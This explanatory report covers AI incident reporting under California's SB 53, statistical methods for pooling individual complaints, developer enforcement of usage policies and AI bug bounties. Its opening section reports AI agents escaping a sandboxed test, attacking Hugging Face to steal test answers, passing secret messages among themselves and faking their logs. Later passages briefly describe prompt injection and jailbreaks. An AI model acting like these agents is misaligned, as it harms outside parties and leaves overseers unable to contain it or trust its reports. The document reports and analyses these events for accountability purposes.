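In July 2026 a more dramatic event also fell outside SB 53, at least according to the state. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models, to steal the answers to the test.

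KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI realised that its own models had caused it during testing. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own.

Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a sort that had not occurred, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth, deception of the developer, has three conditions. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide this. The second condition was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the third would be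 the hardest to meet, since an attack with limited losses falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Evidence of deception came out later that month. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research organisation METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

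The faked logs make the first condition much easier to satisfy, but they do not settle whether the third is met. There is a reasonable case that the incident was reportable, because an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the law lists. But the law also requires a material risk of harm on a very large scale, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. The Office of Emergency Services has kept to its view, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents.

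Arnold and Llerena object that under such a law, a developer doesn't have to report anything until it has established that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has grown, yet the authorities need reports to find out whether those things are true. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failure of safety measures. OpenAI now wants a tougher law as well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A lower threshold would bring in more warnings about dangerous models, but it would not necessarily cover a false accusation or a wrongly refused benefit, which may involve no unusual ability.

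### California's public portal

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents under SB 53. They can do so confidentially through a portal that California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. It must also indicate whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model, which an outsider often can't tell.

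The state must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. The law does not require anyone to answer the sender or pass the report to the developer. Officials may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. By contrast, a large developer must let staff who manage serious risks raise concerns anonymously, and must update them every month on its investigation.

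A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million. Only the state attorney general can bring the case, so an affected person cannot sue under this part of the law.

It is hard to find out what the portal has achieved. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. In the transcript CalMatters published, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents, but he gave no number. He also said the office was still drawing up procedures for responding to reports. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

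The state must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. These will cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, so a report from a member of the public might not be counted. The law exempts the original reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't check them. Legislators cited public safety, which makes sense for a report that describes how to steal a model, but the exemption also covers reports that would be harmless to release.

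California may widen the scheme. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include more incident reporting and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That power would allow officials who received a report to force a change in access. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California has yet to decide how to sort incoming information about incidents.

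Whenever a frontier developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a way for people to contact it. This less noticed clause may help ordinary complainants more than the portal does, because it covers any complaint, however small, and doesn't depend on having an account. The law does not require the developer to reply.

### Finding a pattern in individual reports

Companies that monitor their AI systems automatically can still depend on people to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. The study examined failures in running services, so the figure does not measure how often the public detects harm. Sidhu and colleagues add that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harms whose effects are thinly spread, and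 may learn of them only if the people affected report them.

One such report is weak evidence, because a disabled man whose benefits claim fails cannot tell whether the software treats disabled people unfairly or he was unlucky. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a mechanism called aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular system report their own experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and decides in advance what to do if a certain pattern appears. The administrator looks for faults that show up only across many reports, whereas someone running a bug bounty usually treats each report as a separate fault to fix.

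Complaints on social media already alert developers to some faults, as they did when users noticed GPT-4o's flattery. But the flattery was easy to demonstrate and often funny, and it affected almost everyone. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that other serious faults affect a small group and do not make a popular post.

A related paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), gives a statistical method that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system. If disabled people make up 20% of claimants and send 38% of the complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of 1.9.

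The administrator first chooses a factor, β, that would justify an alarm. With β set at 1.5, disabled claimants would have to account for more than 30% of complaints in the long run. A few early complaints can exceed that share by chance, so the test also demands a margin. In the simpler version of the method, the alarm goes off once the number of reports from the group reaches:

tβμ₀ + ½√(2.07 t ln(G(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

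Here t is the number of reports so far, μ₀ is the group's share of the population, G is the number of groups tested and α is the highest acceptable chance of ever wrongly flagging any group. The first term is the number of reports expected at the alarm level. The second is the margin for chance, which allows for the extra false alarms that could arise because the administrator checks after every report and tests many groups at once.

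Suppose the administrator tests ten groups and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm, and disabled claimants keep sending 38% of the reports.

| Reports so far | From disabled claimants | Needed for an alarm | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 | 52 | No |
| 500 | 190 | 200 | No |
| 1,000 | 380 | 371 | Yes |

The count would reach the alarm threshold at about 770 reports. Small groups would need many more. A group that made up 10% of claimants and sent 19% of the complaints would be just as overrepresented, but it would trigger the alarm only after about 3,200 reports.

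### What biased reporting does

An alarm shows that a group complains more than its size would suggest. The group may have suffered more harm, or its members may be readier to complain. The method separates the two with a quantity called the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports for each real case of harm. A group's risk of harm relative to the average is then:

relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of population) ÷ (the group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ the overall ratio)

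The administrator rarely knows how many reports a group sends per case of harm, relative to claimants in general, and has to assume an upper limit. If disabled claimants send at most 1.25 times as many, an alarm at 1.5 means that their risk is at least 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 times the average. If a charity has been helping them file complaints and the true figure is 2, the minimum falls to 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the alarm no longer shows that the software treats them worse.

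The opposite bias, under-reporting, is more worrying for people who struggle to complain. Suppose claimants with limited English are 10% of all claimants but send 8% of the reports. Their reporting rate is 0.8 times the average, so they appear to be doing better than average and will never trigger an alarm. But if they send only half as many reports per wrongful denial as claimants in general, their real risk of wrongful denial is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times the average.

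The method also requires the administrator to know each group's share of the population. A benefits agency has a list of claimants and a bank has a list of applicants, but nobody has a list of the people ChatGPT has described to someone else, so the method is very hard to apply to harm that general chatbots do to non-users.

### Results on real data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later research had confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The team took reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the order they arrived and tested 29 age and sex groups, with β set to 2.

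They also used a second version of the test, which works like a series of bets that a group is overrepresented. Each report from the group increases the winnings, and every other report reduces them. With 29 groups and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the test flags a group when the original stake has grown 290-fold. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May.

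These dates are encouraging, but the researchers knew in hindsight to search for myocarditis among all the side effects in the database. They suggest that case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted an administrator to look for it at the time.

Their other trial used American mortgage data from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in loan approvals. They counted it as harm when someone with a healthy level of debt for their income was refused a loan. No reporting scheme existed, so they simulated one and varied who complained. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports. Relative risk is the true figure for whichever group the test flagged first.

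| Who was likeliest to complain | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that were worse off, even when most complaints came from people the bank had better reason to refuse. Raising the alarm level made it far slower. A quicker, approximate test was less reliable under the most misleading pattern of complaints. With β at 1.6, the approximate test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, barely any excess harm.

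In two of the three simulations, an applicant's willingness to complain depended on their finances, and in the third, every refused applicant complained. None of the simulations included a group whose members stay silent because they distrust the authorities or don't know the scheme exists, so the results provide little evidence about the claimants with limited English.

### Who acts on the pattern

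Unlike the AI schemes, the vaccine system has a body responsible for acting on what it finds. Patients may report a side effect, and manufacturers and health professionals must report certain ones. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, compare the frequency of reports with a baseline. If a side effect turns up too often, they can investigate further and warn the public, and the findings can lead to new guidelines on who should have the vaccine. The reports are also public, so a university team could rerun the analysis, which nobody outside the state government could do with reports to California's portal.

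American aviation has a similar arrangement in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff. Its analysts alert the organisations that can correct a hazard. Most of the people who report are professionals who know which aircraft or procedure was involved, an advantage that patients with an AI-written note lack.

Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. What one could achieve would depend heavily on who ran it. A non-profit that collected reports about a bank's lending software could use a pattern in them as evidence for a discrimination case. A hospital that collected reports about an AI scribe might find that it makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, and could tell the supplier. If the underlying speech model caused the fault, the supplier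 would still have to raise it with the developer.

A developer that ran its own scheme could act at once, for instance by restoring an earlier version of the model. Dai, Raji and colleagues sketch such a scheme for ChatGPT, with OpenAI as the administrator. Their general definition of an affected population includes users' loved ones, and patients as well as clinicians. But only users may report in the ChatGPT sketch, and only healthcare workers may report in the hospital example.

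## Can an outsider get a developer to enforce its usage policy?

A developer can end some harms without changing the model by enforcing its usage policy and cutting off the person or company responsible. An outsider can report a breach, but the developer decides whether anyone has broken the rules and how to respond.

### A contract between other people

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different prohibitions. Of these policies, 26 mentioned harassment and 21 mentioned privacy, but only eight mentioned medical advice. Whether a harmful use breaches the policy therefore depends partly on whose model it involves.

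Usage policies bind customers by contract. Someone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms, which include the usage policy. A deployer accepts the policy when it buys access to a model. If it buys through a cloud host, the host's contract with the developer may contain different restrictions, and Klyman found it unclear how much these contracts change the published rules. For an open-weight model, the policy is usually part of the licence, but the developer has no account to close if someone ignores it.

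The affected person usually hasn't signed any of these contracts. A child who talks to an AI toy has no agreement with the developer, and neither does a woman whose former partner uses a chatbot to write abuse about her. Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. An outsider can report a breach but usually has no right to a decision, an explanation or an appeal. The main exception so far is the EU's rule on reports of illegal content.

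Governments have done little to make developers enforce their usage policies. Klyman notes that the EU AI Act requires developers to disclose these policies to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but not to enforce them. Chinese rules go further and require providers to act against illegal uses, for instance by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service.

### How developers find and punish breaches

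OpenAI looks for breaches itself and responds to outside reports, according to its EU transparency report for 2024. The search begins with classifiers, programs that score content for signs of a forbidden use. Staff review some of what the classifiers flag. When choosing a sanction, the company considers the law, the severity of the breach and any earlier breaches, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*. Developers can warn users, limit how many requests they may send, or suspend or close their accounts.

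A developer may give a deployer a chance to fix a problem before banning it. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation*, when a deployer's user tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material, OpenAI notifies the deployer, which can ban the user from its app. If the deployer fails to deal with a persistent pattern of such attempts, OpenAI bans the deployer. An OpenAI investigations team also watches for banned people who open new accounts.

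All of these sanctions change access to the model. Usage policies also influence the models themselves, but mostly before release. Klyman gives the example of GPT-4, for which OpenAI reduced the amount of policy-breaking material in the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. A report about one customer does not normally lead to retraining.

### The teddy bear that talked about sex

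Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, a company in Singapore. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested it and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group found that toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12 largely ran on the same technology as chatbots for adults. The safeguards toymakers had added varied in quality and sometimes failed completely. Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was the worst. It discussed sexual fetishes at length and brought up new sexual topics by itself.

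PIRG published the report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and promised a safety audit. It is less clear what happened after that.

| Date | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | OpenAI suspends FoloToy | Access change |
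| Later in November | Kumma returns to sale, and FoloToy's website lists a chatbot from Coze, a ByteDance platform | FoloToy switches models |
| Later in November | FoloToy's customer portal offers two GPT-5.1 models and no longer offers GPT-4o | Access apparently restored, but not confirmed by OpenAI |
| December 2025 | PIRG tests Kumma again and finds that it no longer explains fetishes or how to light matches | Result of changes to the toy |
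| March 2026 | FoloToy still advertises GPT-5.1, but OpenAI tells PIRG the suspension remains in force | Disputed |

AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports the Coze listing, and Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports the GPT-5.1 options. Landymore asked OpenAI and FoloToy whether FoloToy had its access back, but neither answered. He also could not establish which model the bear used by default.

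The December result shows that the toy had improved, but not why. FoloToy said it had spent a week strengthening its filters and child-safety rules, which would be product changes. It had also dropped GPT-4o, and a newer model might have behaved better even with the old filters. OpenAI's suspension may have forced the switch, but bad publicity and the Christmas season also gave FoloToy reasons to make it. The episode did not change GPT-4o itself, which would have given the same answers in another company's toy.

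OpenAI also could not have fixed everything that PIRG found. According to Landymore, Kumma gave its tips on finding knives, pills and matches in tests with a model from Mistral, a French developer. A parent who wanted the developer to act on the matches would have needed to contact Mistral.

This is still one of the clearest examples of outsiders getting a developer to enforce its policy, because the suspension came so soon after the report. But PIRG had bought the toy, tested it systematically and attracted international press coverage. A parent reporting a single alarming conversation would have had much less evidence and publicity, and could not count on an answer within a day.

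### Signing up as a toymaker

In a follow-up published in March 2026, PIRG's researchers tested how easily a company could get access by trying to sign up as deployers with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. The other four wanted only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated a talking teddy bear on three of the five platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each.

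These results cover only sign-up, and a developer that asks nothing at that stage might still catch a dangerous toy once children are using it. OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every deployer, that it acts against those who break them and that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. These measures had not stopped Kumma before PIRG published its tests. One possible reason is that a classifier receives much the same text whether an adult types a question about sex into an app or a child says it to a toy bear. A developer that knew it was supplying a toymaker could apply stricter limits from the start.

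RJ Cross, a co-author of both PIRG reports, argued that developers should at least keep a list of customers who say they are making products for children. Such a list would depend on customers telling the truth, but a false answer would itself give the developer a reason to act.

The rules also differ between a developer's own app and paid access to its models. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic requires users to be 18. But OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models and has said that those companies are responsible for keeping minors safe. Google bars deployers from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed they ran on Gemini. In total, PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and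 teens*.

Some of those advertisements may falsely claim that FoloToy uses GPT-5.1, or the company could have opened an account under another name. Landymore also suggests that it may be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI could check some of these possibilities against its own records, but the public can't, so a parent who reports a banned toymaker has no way to find out whether the ban worked.

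### The account in Tumbler Ridge

A ban can also fail to remove the most serious danger. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of what she wrote about violence, but it had not told the police.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety staff to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to AI minister Evan Solomon how OpenAI had handled the account. An automated system detected it and sent it to human reviewers, who found that the user had broken the usage policy, so OpenAI banned her. The reviewers also considered alerting the police but did not see "credible and imminent planning" of an attack.

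At the time, OpenAI said publicly that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff wanted to alert the police about this account.

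Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. As of late September, OpenAI had not said whether its software had ever flagged the second account, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers failed to detect a danger or reviewers saw it and again decided not to act.

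O'Leary made four promises:

- OpenAI would work with the Canadian government and experts to strengthen its criteria for telling the police, and would be more open about its reports to them.
- It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to help in their own country or region.
- OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, and would periodically reassess how readily its software flags possible violence.

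The most important change predated these promises. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and loosened its criteria so that reviewers could refer a case even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. She added that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 if it had discovered the account today.

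The shooting therefore did not prompt the new criteria. OpenAI contacted the police about the account only after the attack, so the new criteria did not help Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary's letter does not mention any review of accounts that the company had already banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have brought this account back to staff's attention.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, describes the looser criteria as current practice. OpenAI also says it has improved its detection of repeat offenders, but outsiders would find this difficult to judge. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year governments made 794 requests for user data, 28 of them in emergencies, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation. Neither total includes the threats of violence that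 OpenAI reported to police on its own initiative.

Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW, 2026). Eby had already asked the federal government for rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and he described O'Leary's promises as "cold comfort" to those affected (The Logic). In September the province's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

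Victims and their families have sued OpenAI, and the company is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). These proceedings may reveal more about the two accounts than the company has volunteered.

### A warning from the person targeted

The people of Tumbler Ridge could not have reported an account they knew nothing about. A woman in San Francisco says she reported a different account, without result. She sued OpenAI anonymously on 9 April 2026. The allegations below come from the complaint her lawyers filed, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

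Doe's former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to write what looked like clinical reports on her psychology, with scores for traits such as honesty. He sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed the same day, and the company turned him down and said it would consider no further appeals. A day later it apologised for closing the account by mistake and restored it.

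On 13 November Doe emailed OpenAI's support and trust-and-safety addresses. She gave the man's name and email address, called him her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. The next day, a support worker replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it. She heard nothing more. The man's threats became more violent, and police arrested him in January 2026. He faced four felony charges for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

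Doe has not seen her former boyfriend's conversations with ChatGPT. She knows about the ban and its reversal from emails to OpenAI that he copied to her, so her complaint can't show what the reviewers saw or why they changed their minds. OpenAI may also have looked into her report without telling her. When she sued, the company said it was reviewing her claims and had suspended the relevant accounts (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

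OpenAI says it first learned of the situation and suspended the account on 8 April, the day before the suit. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless the people who handled the suspension had never seen her report. On 13 April a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until at least 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

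If Doe's account is accurate, OpenAI decided the man's appeal within a day and then reversed that decision in his favour, but never told Doe what it had decided about her report. He was a paying customer with an account to restore, while she had no contract with the company.

### Reasons for caution

Privacy is one good reason for developers not to act on every warning. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their worst thoughts, and many would stop if they expected a visit from the police. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy. Even reviewing chats is contentious. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a September 2026 lawsuit in which two users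 alleged that outside contractors for OpenAI had read millions of conversations without consent.

Mistakes are unavoidable with so many users. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning violence. A classifier that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will find 495 planners and about 500,000 people who are planning nothing, or roughly 1,000 false alarms for every planner found. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but novelists, angry teenagers and people with violent fantasies may all write things that resemble a plan. If the company reported every flagged user, the police would have to tell the real threats from the false alarms with less information than the company has.

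A report from someone like Doe can supply information the classifier lacks. Doe knew that the woman in the documents was real, that the author was stalking her and that he was sending them to other people. But a stalker could also report his victim and ask OpenAI to close her account. The company warns that people who misuse its complaints process, for instance by sending clearly unfounded reports, may face action. The warning may deter some malicious reports, but it could also worry an honest person who has little proof.

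None of this justifies leaving a named victim without an answer. OpenAI could tell her that it had finished its review and still reveal nothing from the user's conversations. It could also ask her for evidence, such as a police report or a court order, before deciding whether to restrict the account.

### People banned by mistake

Stricter enforcement would also catch more people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub* (2026). No AI Lockout, a website that collects companies' disclosures about bans, has a record of the figures for the previous six months.

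| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the second period and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The success rate for appeals roughly tripled. The company may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

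Applying the 10.6% to all 11.4 million bans would be a mistake. Someone who runs thousands of spam accounts is unlikely to appeal each closure, so people who do appeal are probably more likely than average to have a good case. But some people with a good case will not know how to appeal or will give up. The 11.4 million also includes bans for breaching Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, as well as its usage policy. It does not show how many bans began with a report from an outsider.

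Banned users are in a stronger position than most outsiders who complain, but still not a strong one. OpenAI says it "may" tell users why it sanctioned them and "may" reassess its decision if they appeal. In the meantime, they lose the service and possibly their work. When a developer suspends a deployer, the deployer's customers can lose a product they depend on, even if only a few of them misused it.

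Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour often have to request content that a usage policy forbids, and a classifier can fail to distinguish their requests from those of someone who means to cause harm. Klyman warned that scrupulous enforcement could keep these researchers out, which would leave developers with fewer people looking for faults in their models.

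## Whom do bug bounties serve?

A bug bounty is a programme in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but only of the kinds it has chosen in advance. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, so a researcher can report one before it has hurt anybody. Bounties give people who test models published rules and often an acknowledgement within days, which few other complainants get.

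### From report to repair

Software companies ran bounties long before chatbots became popular, and AI developers have largely copied their procedure. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes for many companies. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2026, a report goes through seven stages:

1. Anthropic publishes the scope, which sets out the faults that qualify. The programme covers the company's infrastructure and code.
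2. The researcher submits one fault per report, with a working demonstration.
3. Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days and triages it, which means deciding whether it is valid, in scope and new.
4. Staff try to reproduce the fault. A report without enough detail for this earns nothing.
5. Anthropic pays the researcher. If several people have reported the same fault, only the first receives a reward.
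6. The company repairs the fault "to the extent feasible".
7. The researcher may publish the finding after Anthropic gives written confirmation.

These rules help a company sort many reports, but they work against people who have been harmed. A patient with a false sentence in her medical notes cannot demonstrate the fault, because she has never used the software and the recording may be gone. Rare errors are also hard to demonstrate. For one kind of flaw, the hijacking of an AI agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to occur in at least half of attempts. Whisper invented text about 1.4 times per 100 clips in the study the AP reported. A fault that rare would fail such a rule unless the same recording reliably triggered it.

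The rule on duplicates causes a different problem. If 100 claimants reported that the same software had wrongly refused them benefits, a bounty would count 99 of their reports as duplicates, though someone looking for a pattern would want all 100.

### What four developers pay for

OpenAI runs three relevant bounties. The oldest, from 2023, covers conventional security faults, and its top reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for dangers that don't count as security faults (OpenAI, 2026). It pays, for example, for reports of ways an attacker's text can trick an AI agent into leaking a user's private information. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500 for serious problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

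The safety bounty also pays people who report ways to evade account bans, such as using a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect in the Tumbler Ridge case.

OpenAI's third bounty is private and rewards only universal jailbreaks that defeat the company's safeguards against biological misuse. A universal jailbreak is a method that makes a model ignore its safety rules across a range of questions. OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement if OpenAI accepts them.

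| Programme | What it pays for | Who may enter | Top reward | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security faults | Researchers and enthusiasts | $100,000 | Advisories, which can credit the reporter |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around bans | Researchers who apply | $7,500 | Number and average size of rewards |
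| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks of biological safeguards | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Faults in infrastructure and code | Researchers outside countries under US sanctions | None given in the policy | Findings that Anthropic has agreed to release |
| Google, AI products | Security faults and some kinds of abuse | Outside researchers | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Total paid |
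| Microsoft, Copilot | Security faults in its AI assistant | Eligible security researchers | $30,000 | Names of people credited |

The Google figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, on the programme's October 2025 launch. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* reserves its highest rewards for faults that any online service might have, such as one that lets an attacker run code on its servers. The two kinds of fault specific to AI, which let an attacker manipulate a model's response or infer secret data from it, earn at most $8,000.

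### Where false and biased answers go

All four companies treat a model's ordinary bad answers differently from security faults. Anthropic's policy places "jailbreaks, harmful content generation, and hallucinations" out of scope and gives an email address for reporting them. Google excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report such content from within the product. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* says hallucinations don't qualify either.

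Microsoft pays nothing for reports of content problems but accepts them through its security portal, under the label "AI derived harm". Its list of concerns covers self-harm, hate speech and fairness, which includes unequal treatment of people from marginalised groups. Microsoft decides whether such a report is in scope for investigation but, unlike with security faults, does not rate its severity. The category for false information applies to content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". A chatbot that wrongly tells a landlord that a tenant missed a payment has no such intent, so the tenant's complaint would not fit that category, although Microsoft says that its list is not exhaustive.

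Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. Someone who gets a harmful answer from Copilot would therefore have to work out whether the fault was in Microsoft's product or in OpenAI's model.

OpenAI's safety bounty is more flexible, because the company may reward other flaws case by case if they open "direct paths to user harm" and have a specific remedy. Taken literally, that wording covers only harm to users, which excludes the tenant, but OpenAI could interpret it more broadly.

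These four developers are not unusual. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how many policies explicitly included or excluded certain faults.

| Fault | Policies including it | Policies excluding it |
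|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that the model obeys) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because so few policies discuss AI. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 events from the AI Incident Database that involved these companies. Most of the events concerned harmful content, which companies were less willing to accept reports about. The database may overstate the share of shocking content because it relies on news stories, but security faults are clearly a minority of what the public hears about.

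Companies have practical reasons for these exclusions. In 2023 OpenAI argued that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs", according to TechTarget. Engineers can fix a security flaw and check that it stays fixed, but a model that no longer produces one false claim may still produce others. Other companies told researchers that such output was normal for a language model, or that they could not reproduce it.

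A bounty for false answers could also attract an enormous number of reports. In October 2026, Google suspended a separate bounty for its open-source software until 2027 because of a surge in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Finding a mistake in a chatbot's answers takes much less skill than finding a security flaw in software, so a reward for each mistake would be even easier to exploit.

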